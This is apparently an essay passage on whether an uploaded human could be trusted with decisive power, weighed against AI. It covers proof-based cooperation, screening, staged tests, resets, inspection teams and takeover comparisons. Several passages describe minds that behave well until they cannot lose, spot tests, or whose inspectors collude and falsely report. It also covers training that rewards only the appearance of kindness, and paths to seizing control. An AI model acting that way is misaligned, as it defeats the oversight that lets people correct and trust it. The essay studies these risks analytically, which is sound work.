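An upload might provide better evidence, because other people could read the files that make up its mind. Game theorists have studied what players can achieve when they can read each other this way, mostly in the prisoner's dilemma. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) uses a version in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Each gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets 0. Each player does better by defecting, whatever the other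 does, so two self-interested players get 1 each.

Now suppose each player submits a computer program that reads the other's program before choosing. One simple solution is a program that cooperates if the other program is identical to itself and defects otherwise. If both players submit it, both get 2, and neither can gain by switching to another program. *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2022) traces this solution through four works published between 1984 and 2004. But the solution is fragile, because if one player adds even a comment that doesn't affect what the code does, the programs are no longer identical and both defect.

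*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014) offers a sturdier solution, in which programs look for mathematical proofs about each other. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) gives a simple example, a program that defects unless it can prove that the other will cooperate. Two such programs cooperate with each other because of Löb's theorem, a result in logic. By this theorem, a formal system that can prove "if statement S is provable, then S is true" can also prove S. The programs can prove that if there is a proof that both will cooperate, both will. They can therefore prove that both will cooperate. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria of the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2022) reports that different proof-seeking programs also cooperate with one another.

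In the trust game, only the upload would have to be readable, because people choose first. In 1999, Yudkowsky wrote that he would not trust any mind, including his own, unless he could see its source code.

But someone can have a complete copy of an upload's files without understanding them. The programs in these games are short, and nobody knows how to prove anything comparable about a network of 86 billion neurons. The proof would also have to cover everything the upload might later learn or change about itself. And people would need to keep control of the hardware to know that the mind they had inspected was the one running.

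Readable minds don't guarantee cooperation either. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* notes that mutual defection is still an equilibrium, meaning that if both players submit programs that always defect, neither can gain by changing theirs alone. Transparency might also help copies of one upload cooperate against everyone else, because they could recognise one another far more easily than biological humans could understand any of them.

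### Screening and oaths

Lorrey proposed questioning candidates with lie detectors and voice stress analysers. Screening would work by raising *q*, the chance that the chosen candidate will keep her word.

Suppose 80% of candidates would keep their promise, and a test passes 95% of them but only 20% of the others. Among those who pass, 95.0% would keep their word, just short of the 95.2% that the basic game requires. A second test with the same accuracy would raise the figure to 98.9%, but only if its errors were independent of the first test's, and a skilled liar might fool both. If half the untrustworthy candidates could pass the first test, as den Otter's warning about the really dangerous types suggests, the figure after that test would be only 88%.

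Nobody could measure these error rates beforehand, because that would require giving many people decisive power and counting how many abused it. The test also applies to the candidate as she is now, so any later change in her values would lower the figure further.

An oath would work differently, by making a breach more painful to the upload's conscience. In a separate message that afternoon, Yudkowsky took up Lorrey's question about keeping one's word on principle. He thought people swear on their honour for two reasons. They know their judgement can fail, so they adopt an absolute rule to stop themselves from doing something that only seems right. Other people also won't trust anything less than an absolute rule.

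Yudkowsky applied this to himself, saying he would not use humanity for spare atoms under any conditions. He made no exception even for becoming superintelligent, because a paranoid schizophrenic might believe he *was* superintelligent. But he expected a mind that really was superintelligent to abandon the rule, because its justification was human fallibility and a superintelligence would see that this no longer applied.

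That conclusion depends on which kinds of mistakes intelligence prevents. A superintelligent upload might never make an arithmetic error but still be wrong about whether its values were sound, especially if they had drifted for centuries. It would then still need the rule. Yudkowsky's second reason could also still apply, since people would still want an absolute rule, though the upload would need their trust less.

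Lorrey compared his oath to an oath of office, but other people usually help enforce an oath of office. If a president breaks one, judges, generals and officials, who have sworn oaths of their own, may refuse to obey. An upload that filled all these jobs with copies of itself would not have this check.

### Uploading many people

Lorrey also suggested building restrictions into the first uploads, like the laws in Isaac Asimov's stories that forbid robots to harm humans. The restrictions would last until a fixed number of people had uploaded, say 10,000, so that other uploads could limit the harm any one of them did. He thought this would preserve Crocker's reason for altruism, because Crocker would still need other people's cooperation.

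In the game, the restrictions would at first prevent the uploaded person from breaking the promise, and the other uploads would later make breaking it risky. But engineers who can't interpret a scanned brain couldn't write "do no harm" into it. They could more easily limit the machine it runs on, such as by capping its speed and cutting it off from networks. These limits would last only while other people controlled the machine.

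Once the restrictions ended, safety would depend heavily on whether uploads could combine their strength. If 5% of the 10,000 wanted to seize power, 9,500 others could oppose those 500, which is reassuring if the larger group can act together and notice trouble in time. But if a single upload could secretly pull ahead of all the rest, 500 people would be ready to try it. The rule would also have to count people, not copies, or one rich person could meet the target with 9,999 copies of himself.

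Den Otter's plan for a group to upload together would give no one a head start, but the members' abilities could soon diverge. If one upload improved by 10% a week and another by 11%, the second would be 60% more capable than the first after a year and more than two and a half times as capable after two.

Someone would also have to operate the uploading equipment. In December 1999 Yudkowsky offered to upload the group, start them all together and walk away. He also offered to be uploaded as a judge who would keep the others in step without being upgraded himself, or to write an AI for the job. Den Otter replied that Yudkowsky was clever enough to hide almost anything in the AI's source code, so "it would all come down to trust". He still thought Yudkowsky more trustworthy than most people and called the AI an elegant compromise.

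The following March, they were still debating whether a group whose members could trust one another no more than they trusted AIs would have to put an overseeing mind in charge anyway. Den Otter agreed that this was one of the points in dispute. If the group did need an overseer, uploading together would only move the trust problem from the uploads to that overseer.

Lorrey's plan, like den Otter's, would protect the uploads from one another better than it would protect biological humans, because ten thousand evenly matched uploads could agree to take over everything else.

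### Testing and resetting copies

Copying would allow far more thorough tests of someone's character than any employer can run. Shulman suggests putting copies of a saved upload through exhaustive psychological tests and staged situations while observers examine the software directly. Any later copy of the same saved state would start with the motives the testers had studied, and regular resets would keep it close to those motives.

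If 300 independent tests produce no failures, people can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 1%, which is well under the rate of almost 5% that the basic game allows. But the tests may not be independent, because identical copies in identical situations may all behave the same way. In that case, 300 tests would provide no more evidence than one. Testers would need to vary the situations, and the result would hold only for situations similar to those they tried.

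The copy might also suspect that she was in a test. Bradley and Saad (2025), in *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment*, describe a fictional company that repeatedly tricks an emulation called Emma into thinking she has escaped, then gives her false opportunities to copy herself or exterminate her enemies. They add that even after her release, the company could leave her unsure whether she was still in training.

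That uncertainty could restrain an upload with no conscience. In the trust game, the upload gets 80 for keeping its word. If it tries to seize power instead, it gets 100 if the opportunity is real, or 0 if the opportunity is a test and the testers stop it. It therefore does better to keep its word when it thinks the probability of a test is more than 20%. But this restraint is weakest for a much more intelligent upload, where people need it most, because such a mind would be better at noticing flaws in a simulated world. It would stop behaving well as soon as it was sure that the opportunity was real.

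Resetting has a similar limit, since somebody must be able to do it. Shulman's copies accept deletion because they care about their group's aims. A copy that had changed its mind about those aims might refuse, and if it already had a decisive advantage, nobody could reset it.

### Joint inspection teams

Shulman also considers how two groups of uploads that distrust each other could enforce a treaty, such as one restricting dangerous technology. Each group would contribute copies to joint inspection teams. The teams would work inside an open-source program that protected them from tampering, and all their members would see the same sensory feeds. They could test anyone for violations, and every member could raise the alarm independently.

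The inspectors might learn secrets that would help one side attack the other. Shulman would allow them to send only short, public messages, which would leave little room for coded information. He would also return them regularly to earlier saved states, so that they forgot what they had seen.

In the game, inspection would expose a breach early, while the other side was still strong enough to respond. This could work well between two groups of similar power. But biological humans think too slowly to inspect fast uploads themselves. They would have to send other uploads to do it, and would then need some reason to trust those inspectors. If the inspectors on both sides came to prefer each other's company to that of slow humans, they might falsely report that all was well.

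A government could reduce this risk by drawing its inspectors from many different people and running some of them at ordinary human speed, so that biological colleagues could get to know them. The slow inspectors would miss a lot, but they could at least ask the fast ones to explain themselves.

### Granting power in stages

The company in Bradley and Saad's story follows a policy of "incremental scaling". Emma's abilities grow gradually from a rudimentary level, and if a gain exceeds the current limit, the engineers reverse it. People could take a similar approach with an uploaded person, giving her a little more speed or responsibility at a time and watching how she used it.

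Each early stage would put less at risk. If the worst the upload could do was worth −10, people would need only a 67% chance that she would keep her word. They could also respond to a breach by taking power away, which would restore the advantages of repeated dealing. Slow growth would ease Powell's problem too, because she could share the benefits while people still had something to bargain with.

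Granting power in stages could expose weaknesses that interviews miss. The leaders in the Swiss experiment grew more selfish as they gained power, which an observer would not have expected from their earlier statements about responsible leadership.

But stages would not expose an upload who behaved perfectly until they could no longer lose. Suppose that of 100 candidates, 80 would always keep their word, 15 would abuse even a little power and five would wait until they could no longer lose. The early stages might remove all 15. Of the remaining 85, 94% would be trustworthy, which is below the 95% threshold for the final stage. More small stages wouldn't help, because the five would pass every one.

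Unlike the earlier steps, the step that gives an upload a decisive advantage is one people can't reverse. Granting power gradually is therefore most useful if people stop before that step. To do so, people would have to be able to tell where it was, and the upload would have to be unable to take it alone.

People might also want an upload to return power at the end of a term. Zia's case suggests that an upload would be more likely to do this if it could step down safely. *3. Uploading*, a forum essay, considers whether the world would be better with a luxurious kind of witness protection for dictators who were ready to retire. A similar arrangement for uploads might include a guaranteed computer of their own and protection from deletion.

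### Votes for copies

*3. Uploading* also describes how an upload could take over peacefully. If every copy could vote, an upload could win an election by making enough copies of itself. The essay proposes allowing one vote and one set of rights for each biological person who was uploaded. All of that person's copies would share them, however many there were, and so would the original person if she was still alive in her own body.

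This changes what an upload could gain by copying itself, but only if it still obeyed the political system. An upload with a decisive advantage could ignore the election. It could also use its wealth or skill at persuasion to influence voters, without adding any votes of its own.

The essay acknowledges that much stronger controls would be necessary. It suggests that uploads who wanted abilities such as faster thinking might have to give up mental privacy, accept changes that made them care more about others, or live under close supervision. To enforce the rules, it calls for a legal system run by an AI at least twice as intelligent as the smartest upload. People would then have to trust the AI with the power they had been unwilling to give the upload.

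Sharing a vote could become unfair as well. A hundred copies who had lived apart for 200 subjective years might have different jobs, friends and political opinions, yet each would have only a hundredth of a vote. They might reasonably say they were now a hundred people. Giving each of them a full vote would bring back the problem, because anyone could then gain votes by copying herself and waiting.

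### What these safeguards would do to the upload

Most of these arrangements would be serious wrongs if anyone imposed them on an innocent human. Bradley and Saad list ten ways the company wrongs Emma. It creates her for its own purposes, destroys many versions of her, makes her suffer, deceives her, brainwashes her, watches her constantly, exploits her work, confines her, stunts her abilities and denies her any political voice.

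In the story, engineers erase her memory whenever she makes a choice they dislike, then adjust her mind and test her again. They make her feel stress or fear whenever she has an unwanted thought, until she stops having it. She lives through about ten million subjective years of this in less than two calendar years. Copies of her then go through another ten billion years of testing before the company releases her.

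Bradley and Saad don't claim that this is likely, or that it is impossible to make an emulation safe without wronging it. They argue that anyone who tries must avoid or justify all ten wrongs. Doubting that emulations are conscious doesn't remove the difficulty, because Bradley and Saad think that even a 1% chance that Emma's interests matter as much as a human's would call for a justification, given how many copies there would be and how long they would live.

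The company might reply that Emma's life is good overall and that it could make up for her suffering with pleasure. Bradley and Saad answer with an example from the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel, who says he couldn't justify stealing $1,000 from a colleague by pointing out that he had supported her pay rise. A happy life for one copy also wouldn't compensate another copy that the company had deleted.

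Self-defence is a stronger argument, since an upload might threaten everyone. A commenter on *3. Uploading* calls enslaving and experimenting on such a mind "pretty dystopian" but would accept it if humanity's survival were at stake. Bradley and Saad point out that many versions of Emma never threatened anyone. They compare destroying her to assassinating innocent scientists whose skills could one day cause a disaster. The company also created the danger it claims to be defending against.

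Or the company might say that a less scrupulous rival would otherwise get there first. Bradley and Saad consider this reasoning self-fulfilling, because companies create the race they fear if they all act on it. The race would slow down if none of them did.

Their argument needs some adjustment for the schoolteacher. Emma's makers build her from the brain scans of thousands of volunteers, so no earlier Emma could have agreed to anything. The schoolteacher exists before her scan and could consent to tests, supervision and even some deception, as volunteers in psychology experiments sometimes do. But she would need to understand what she was agreeing to. Den Otter suggested in August 1999 that the first human test subjects should preferably be people who did not grasp the full potential of being uploaded, and he thought "clueless" but eager volunteers would be easy to find. Such people might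 be less likely to seize power, but they could not give informed consent.

A medical volunteer can usually leave a trial at any time. If the upload had the same right, a dangerous one could leave just before the testers caught her. People could let her leave only if she gave up her claim to greater power. She might then live at an ordinary speed with the same legal rights as anyone else. This would protect people without trapping her, as long as an upload without greater power was not already dangerous.

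The problem would remain for copies that testers created only to test, because deleting them afterwards would kill them. Storing them instead would avoid killing them at once, but Bradley and Saad ask how anyone would ensure that the backups were not eventually destroyed. Testers could reduce the harm by using few copies, avoiding cruel tests and giving each copy somewhere to live afterwards, but they would then learn less.

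Refusing to give an upload more power is easier to justify than damaging the mind she has. Bradley and Saad count limits on Emma's abilities as stunting her, and deliberately impairing the schoolteacher's memory would clearly wrong her. But nobody has a right to think 1,000 times faster than their neighbours or to command their armies, and withholding these powers would leave her with no less than other people have.

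Harsh safeguards could also make the upload more likely to break her promise. People don't usually think a promise made to get out of a cell is binding. If she learned that her makers had deceived and deleted thousands of her copies, she might think hers isn't binding either, and she would have a grievance against the people she had promised to protect.

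## Whether an uploaded human would be safer than an artificial mind

Some people accept that an uploaded person would be hard to trust but would still choose one over an equally powerful artificial mind, because the upload would at least start out as a particular person. Others would prefer a mind that engineers designed without the selfishness that evolution gave humans. They disagree partly because people use the word "aligned" to mean several different things.

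### Aligned with whom, and how closely

Alignment is how closely a powerful mind's aims match the interests of the people it affects. Calling a mind aligned is vague unless we say which people we mean and how close the match must be. Suppose the mind could arrange the world exactly as it liked. We could score the result for each person from 0 (as bad for them as death) to 100 (the best life they could have). The same mind might score 95 for one person and 10 for her neighbour.

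A perfect copy of the schoolteacher would want what she wants, so it would score well for her. But it would treat her neighbour as she would if she had the same power, because copying her does not make her think better of him. *3. Uploading* warns against assuming that humans must be aligned with human values because they have them. Stalin had human values, and people still need locks to protect themselves from others who have them.

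Even a copy and its original can have conflicting goals, because some desires, which philosophers call indexical, refer to whoever has them. A man who wants *himself* to be rich will have to compete with his copy for the same money, but if he wants malaria to disappear, they will both want the same thing.

*3. Uploading* sets a very strict standard for alignment with everyone. A well-aligned mind would have no selfish desires. Its only ultimate goal would be what was best for the people it served, and it would value its own survival only as a way to keep helping. The essay compares such a mind to an angel and concludes that not even the best human upload would qualify. But people could live safely with a mind that failed this standard, such as a ruler who spent her days gardening and left everyone free.

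People want a powerful mind to be useful as well as harmless. *What is it to solve the alignment problem?* counts the problem as solved only if, among other things, we can get a significant portion of the benefits that superintelligent AI could bring.

| Standard | What the mind must want | Would a perfect copy of a decent woman meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| Loose alignment with the original | That the original survives in reasonable comfort | Almost certainly |
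| Close alignment with the original | Everything she wanted before the scan, including what she wanted for herself | Only if few of her desires were indexical |
| Loose alignment with everyone | That other people stay alive and free | Only if she wanted this strongly enough and power doesn't change her |
| Close alignment with everyone | Only what is best for all | No |

Biological humans mainly need an upload to be loosely aligned with everyone. Showing only that it would look after its original doesn't establish that it is aligned this broadly.

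### Emulation as a platform for safe AI

In the talk *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, Anna Salamon and Carl Shulman make a practical case for uploading people before anyone builds a powerful AI. They argue that a powerful mind will rearrange the world to suit its goals, and that most ways of doing this on a large scale would kill us. Possible minds could have far more varied values than the animals we know, so designing one that would keep us alive would require great precision. We would know more about an emulation's goals because it would copy them from a particular person.

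Since uploads would be more or less like humans, people could work out many of the safety arrangements before the technology existed. Uploads might also have much more time to think. Salamon points out that the United States was four years ahead of the next country in building an atomic bomb. If a country had a similar lead in emulation and ran uploaded researchers at 1,000 times human speed, they would have 4,000 subjective years to design a safe AI before anyone caught up.

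She also mentions Yudkowsky's joke, "Moore's Law of Mad Science", that the minimum IQ needed to destroy the world drops by one point every 18 months. Uploads would speed up as computers got faster, so the AI programs they were testing would not seem to get any faster, and the uploads would find it easier to keep track of what those programs were doing.

Salamon and Shulman did not think a world of uploads could last. Uploaded researchers could design AI faster than biological ones, and groups of copies might take over first. They expected such a world to end in human extinction, totalitarianism, or a controlled or uncontrolled intelligence explosion (a rapid growth in the abilities of AI). They thought emulation would probably improve the odds of a good outcome.

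Much of the benefit depends on how fast the uploaded researchers would think. At five times human speed, probably the limit on hardware like today's, a four-year lead would give them only 20 subjective years. The argument also assumes that the researchers are trustworthy to begin with and that their values would not drift during that time.

Salamon was least certain whether anyone could make emulation come first. Emulation needs fast hardware, brain imaging and an understanding of how neurons compute, and progress in any of the three could also speed up AI modelled on the brain. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* is more sceptical and calls the safety case weak. It says emulations are not obviously more trustworthy than AI, and that people could probably learn most of what emulations would reveal about human values more easily from humans and language models.

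### Upload sufficiency

*Alignment as uploading with more steps*, a 2025 forum post, goes further and suggests that emulation may be the only way to align a powerful mind with anyone. As an existence proof, the writer imagines scanning a person's brain and running a faster copy. The writer believes that their own copy would not scheme against them, because they would never exploit it and already care about future versions of themselves, whatever those versions run on. They conclude that a stronger mind can be closely aligned with a weaker one, but suspect that this is possible essentially only in cases of this kind.

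- *Weak upload sufficiency:* a typical emulation cares at least a little about its original.
- *Strong upload sufficiency:* an emulation can be almost perfectly aligned with its original.
- *Weak upload necessity:* it is very difficult in practice to build a mind that is smarter than a typical person and aligned with her, unless it is built around an emulation of her.
- *Strong upload necessity:* it is impossible to build a perfectly aligned successor that is not an emulation.

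The writer is confident that weak sufficiency holds and thinks strong sufficiency is roughly true of some people but not others. Weak sufficiency implies that an emulation that took over the world would protect its original and try to ensure that no later version of itself took her apart for her atoms. The writer accepts that torture could turn an emulation against its original, and that strong sufficiency would probably weaken into weak sufficiency, or something worse, as the two became less alike.

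Weak sufficiency would protect only one person in eight billion, the original whose brain was scanned. The scanning method that many expect to come first would destroy her brain, leaving no original to protect. The writer rejects "human values" as a target and argues only for aligning one mind with one person.

They propose emulating many people, more than ten once the technology was well tested and eventually perhaps everyone. If some turned out to be sociopaths, the rest would band together and enforce norms, "exactly like we do now". Like Lorrey's plan for 10,000 uploads, this would work only while no upload could defeat the others combined.

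The post also considers friends, parents and altruists, who all seem to be aligned with people they are not copies of. Friends understand each other by imagining each other's thoughts, which the writer sees as a partial form of copying. Parents care about their children but also train them to want what their parents want. Altruists are the hardest case for upload necessity. A truly selfless altruist's values would hardly refer to the altruist, so altruists might be nearly aligned with one another. The writer accepts this as a possible counterexample but suspects that each altruist would build a slightly different ideal world.

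The altruist is the most hopeful of these examples for biological humans, because he cares about strangers who aren't copies of him. But caring about the world as a whole is different from wanting the people in it to stay alive and free, as Crocker's remark about humanity's atoms showed.

Several commenters worried less about whether a copy would match its original than about who the original would be. One had met a charming chief executive who seemed to place no moral value on other people. The same commenter described distant ancestors who were already free to worship as they chose but left to found communities where nobody was allowed to disagree. A mind perfectly aligned with such people could be worse for everyone else than a mind that cared about nothing human.

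### Wei Dai's reservations

Wei Dai raised a different worry in the same discussion, that people with the resources of whole stars or galaxies might do terrible things with them or waste them. The writer thought that good government could prevent the worst, and was less concerned about losing 10–20% of the future's potential value because their first aim was to stop AI from killing everyone.

The writer had suggested choosing the first few batches of uploads for their philosophical ability, so that an early mistake would not become permanent. Dai replied that such a group would not represent humanity. It would contain far more atheists, for instance, and many people would oppose the plan for that reason. He also asked why the first uploads would upload anybody else once they had power. The writer said that they would probably try to include many rationalists (members of the online community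 the forum belongs to) in the second batch, and would not make themselves sole ruler. These are good intentions from someone who has no power yet, and they offer little to people outside that community.

Dai's deepest objection is that even a flawless copy of a person might fail to get values right. Most people's wishes are vague and partly inconsistent. If there are facts about how someone ought to turn them into definite values, an uploaded person might be unable to discover those facts, or might not care to try. The post mostly assumes that there are no such facts and that a person's values are about as complex as the person's mind, so the only way to work them out is to run the mind. Dai asked whether anyone should rest a safety plan on an assumption that philosophers are unlikely to settle in time. The writer replied that the plan would still work if the assumption was wrong, as long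 as some uploads could find the right answer or build an AI that could.

Dai would pause AI development, probably for decades, until people understood how philosophical reasoning works. They would then build an AI that was extremely good at philosophy to help solve the remaining problems. He thought uploading carefully chosen people was "somewhat ok albeit a lot scarier", partly because power corrupts and partly because selfish values might be the correct ones, or the ones that minds tend to reach. As the writer pointed out, Dai was comparing uploads with an AI that nobody yet knows how to build.

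### Yudkowsky in 1999 and 2018

Yudkowsky has taken both sides on whether an uploaded human would be safer than an artificial mind. In his reply to Lorrey on 25 March 1999, he wrote that he would trust Elisson, a planned artificial mind, over himself, stressing that he meant this personally. He believed he understood how both human motives and Elisson's worked. He thought den Otter trusted his own mind only because he didn't know how it worked.

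In 2018, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute published Eliezer Yudkowsky's criticisms of a plan by Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher. Christiano hoped to combine many imitations of a human, each working for perhaps a day, into a system more capable than any of them. Yudkowsky doubted that the plan would work, but he liked the idea of imitating humans exactly. An exact imitation would have the same alignment as the person it imitated, and Yudkowsky would be fairly comfortable with somebody giving Christiano or Carl Shulman "the keys to the universe" and expecting them to hand the keys back later.

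Training that rewards visible results can produce a mind with hidden aims, whereas an exact copy of Christiano would have only Christiano's aims. Yudkowsky gives the example of training an AI to write a program that solves Rubik's Cubes. People can easily check that the program solves them, but not that it does nothing else, such as manipulating the computer's memory to send out mobile-phone signals.

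His statements of 1999 and 2018 don't necessarily conflict, because he compared different things. In 1999 he compared an ordinary human with an artificial mind whose motives he thought he could read. In 2018 he compared two men he respected with learning systems that might have aims nobody could see. He also expected the two men to hold the power only for a while. Some readers find the remark obvious, while others think he wasn't cynical enough.

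The reason he gave in 1999 doesn't favour the AI systems that companies build today. Training sets billions of numbers in these systems, and nobody writes their values line by line. Having the complete file of those numbers is rather like having a complete brain scan. Researchers sometimes try to explain in words what one part of a network does, then replace that part with something that follows the explanation. A participant in a 2025 discussion of AI takeover said that such replacements tend not to work.

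The 2018 argument has its own weakness, because it requires the imitation to be exact. Yudkowsky would still feel fairly safe with an imitation that was just like Christiano but five IQ points less intelligent, if he could be sure that this was the only difference. He would not feel safe with one that only fooled people into thinking it was human, because it could have any aim that a human could not detect. He also thought that exact imitation was harder than outperforming a person. For example, a machine that played Go so much like the Japanese master Shusaku that a scholar couldn't tell them apart would be harder to build than one that could beat him. An AI that could learn to imitate a whole person by watching her would already be dangerously powerful. Christiano agreed that perfect imitation would avoid the problem of hidden aims, but he thought it implausible and was relying on other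 methods.

Scanning a brain avoids some of this difficulty, because engineers would copy the parts that produce behaviour instead of guessing at them from outside. *Alignment as uploading with more steps* proposes an intermediate method, in which a program learns to predict a person's actions with the help of recordings from their brain. At first the recordings would be recent enough to make prediction easy. They would get older as training went on, so the program would have to learn how the person decides. The writer would start with an untrained network so that, if the method failed, the result would probably not be much smarter than the person.

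Yudkowsky's criticism of combining many copies also applies to uploads. He imagines a crowd of good people who each carry out one tiny step of a computation without knowing what the whole computation does, so their goodness has no influence on the result. A million copies of the schoolteacher could be in the same position if each handled a small piece of a government's work. An organisation of decent copies might do things that any one of them would have refused to do.

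### What half-finished emulation research would produce

Even if uploads were safer than AI, trying to make them might bring dangerous AI sooner. *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* argues that completing whole brain emulation would be very good, but completing between 5% and 95% of the work would be quite bad. A partial emulation might capture what makes brains powerful without what makes people kind, and AI companies would be the first to find uses for it.

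Whether the research is worth funding depends heavily on the chance of finishing it. Suppose a complete success would be worth 50, a project that stalled halfway −10, and one that learned nothing 0. With a 10% chance of success and a 60% chance of stalling, the research is worth −1 on average. If the chance of success rises to 15% and the chance of stalling falls to 55%, it is worth 2. These figures are invented, but they show how a small disagreement about the odds could lead two people to opposite conclusions about funding the work.

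Researchers might try to avoid the dangerous middle stages in three ways. They could copy a brain without trying to understand it, but this would probably fail, according to the article, and tools that could copy a whole brain could copy a useful piece of one earlier. They could work in secret, but the project would need so many people for so many years that something would probably leak. They could leave out the slow changes in neurons that make learning possible. The result might then act like a person for a minute or so, which, according to the article, would make it about as useful as a language model.

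The article compares this with AI safety research, arguing that people who studied AI to make it safe ended up making it more capable without finding out how to align it. It also mentions Flourish, a company with $500 million that wants to discover the brain's "core algorithm".

The case rests on a forecast with little historical support. The article accepts that AI has borrowed little from neuroscience so far, which it attributes to neuroscience's limited progress. It also allows that emulation research would do less harm if someone else had already worked out the dangerous parts. Similarly, the more capable AI systems become without copying the brain, the less a partial emulation could add to them. One reply mostly agrees with the article but makes an exception for mapping the brain's wiring, which it describes as one of the most promising things to fund.

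### Davidson's comparison of two takeovers

In *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover*, Davidson (2025) compares an AI that seizes control of the world with a person or small group that uses AI to do so. He leans towards thinking that the AI would be less bad, though he calls his note rough and is not confident in its conclusions. His human rulers are biological, but most of the factors he considers also matter for uploads.

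The first factor is how decent each kind of mind is before it gets power. Humans fall well short of their own moral standards. Evolution often rewarded selfishness, and everyday life still does when nobody notices. Davidson thought the AI systems of early 2025 were kinder, more honest and more patient than people, because their trainers rewarded them for this and could monitor them far more closely than society monitors anyone. He expected later systems to learn mostly from automated tasks, which would reward getting things done and might leave them less kind.

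Readers challenged this on the forum LessWrong, in the comments on *Human Takeover Might Be Worse than AI Takeover*. Some objected that training rewards the appearance of kindness, so a clever enough AI would behave well during training whatever its aims, and its good behaviour would reveal little about them. Others said that people talk more kindly than they act, and that AI systems might do the same once they faced real temptations. A comment on the January version, *Human takeover might be worse than AI takeover*, quoted experiments on older models. GPT-3.5 cooperated in about 65% of prisoner's dilemmas, compared with 37% for humans, but in another study successive generations of GPT-4o agents ended up always defecting. The models, as the commenter noted, had nothing to gain or lose, whereas the Swiss students who took money from their followers were playing for real money.

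The second factor is what we could infer from a takeover about the values of whoever carried it out. Suppose we rate values on a scale where the average human is 0 and the average AI is better, at 1. We know less about AI, so its ratings are more spread out, with a standard deviation of 3 compared with 1 for humans. Suppose also that ratings follow a bell curve, and that only minds rated below −2 would seize power. About 2% of humans and 16% of AIs would do it. The average rating would be −2.4 for those humans and −3.6 for those AIs. So even if AIs had better values on average, those that seized power could have worse values than the humans who did.

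Davidson drew a graph with this shape and explained why it might mislead. Whether a mind seizes power may depend mostly on how much it respects laws, property and other people's freedom, and less on what it would do with the world afterwards. If the two were unrelated, the averages among those who seized power would stay at 0 and 1, and the AI would be the better ruler. Davidson thought the truth was somewhere in between. He also thought the humans most likely to seize power would be unusually ruthless and self-obsessed, which counts against them. But a takeover carried out mainly with AI might reward technical foresight more than ruthlessness, so such a person might not resemble past dictators.

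The commenter evhub thought the answer depended on how hard alignment is. If it is easy, an AI that takes over probably has mostly good values, but if it is hard, the training failures that let the AI take over probably also gave it bad values. Davidson expected an AI to care about things that humans can recognise, because people and AI systems sort the world into similar concepts. A critic replied that AI systems often learn a different goal from the intended one, as when a system that was supposed to identify tumours learned to identify rulers instead.

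The critic added that an AI would be more likely than a human to cause extinction, since almost no competent person wants that. Another participant answered that past conquerors needed other people, and that a conqueror who could replace everyone with artificial companions might not keep many humans alive. The critic thought most people's desires depended on other humans, even if they only wanted to see them cower, and doubted that substitutes would satisfy them. Whether a ruler would still want other humans matters most for an upload, because it could fill the world with copies of itself.

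Davidson thought an AI much less likely than a human to torture enemies out of revenge or sadism, because neither evolution nor its trainers would have given it those motives. He suggested, however, that a secure ruler would have less practical reason to hurt anyone. He also expected an AI to be more competent and less likely to make a catastrophic mistake, though a human who followed an AI's advice could do equally well.

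| Factor | Biological human using AI | AI | Upload |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pressure to be selfish before taking power | Evolution and ordinary life | Training, which may reward only the appearance of kindness | Evolution and ordinary life |
| What gaining power reveals | Probably ruthlessness | That part of its training failed | Ruthlessness if it seized power, much less if others chose it |
| Revenge and sadism | Possible | Less likely | Possible |
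| Wish for human company | Usually strong | Uncertain | Strong at first, but it might edit the wish out |
| Sleep, ageing and a single body | Present unless technology removes them | Absent | Absent |
| Competence | Human, with AI advice | Very high | Human at first, with AI advice |

One commenter preferred a human tyrant to an AI because humans sleep, die and have one body that others can hurt. An upload would have none of these limits but would keep a human's capacity for revenge. But people might give an upload power because of its good character, in which case Davidson's point about ruthless people seizing power would not apply. The comparison therefore depends heavily on how the upload came to power, and a retired schoolteacher whom others chose may be a better prospect than either of the rulers Davidson considered.

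### Stated commitments and conduct

AI systems can also describe how they would use power. In the LessWrong discussion, a participant described asking Claude Sonnet 3.6, a language model made by Anthropic, whether a stronger version of itself would serve as a temporary guardian of humanity. The reply included almost everything Lorrey could have wanted from a candidate. Claude replied that it would hesitate to take power unless this was necessary to prevent a catastrophe, would accept checks and balances, and would work to hand power back. It also mentioned the risk that power might corrupt its values.

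The participants disagreed about how far to trust such words. One thought Claude was a character that the underlying system plays, and that the same system could play a cruel character if given different instructions. Another replied that if someone plays a role in every relevant situation, the role is who they are. But no one had observed Claude in a situation where it had just taken over the world. The sceptic expected the current Claude to keep acting kindly even if someone convinced it that it ruled the world, and was more worried about a far more capable system that might understand kindness differently. Such a system might decide, for example, that people would be happiest drugged and locked up somewhere safe.

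A single conversation can't show whether Claude would have kept its word. The same doubt applies to an upload, because a candidate for power can describe a good ruler accurately without being one.

Some of the sceptic's reasons don't apply to an uploaded human. The schoolteacher's promise would come from the same brain she had when she kept or broke her earlier promises over forty years, and people who knew her could say whether she had kept them. A language model learns to write about integrity from other people's words, and different instructions can make it write the opposite a minute later. The schoolteacher's words would therefore be better evidence about her than Claude's were about Claude, at least for the kinds of situation in which people had seen her keep her promises.

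An AI might be easier to keep unchanged than an upload. One participant suggested appointing an AI that had stopped learning, so that holding power could not change it. It would need only enough intelligence to stop anyone from building a superintelligence during an agreed pause, after which people could replace it. An upload could hardly serve under the same restriction, because it would have to keep learning to work as a mind.
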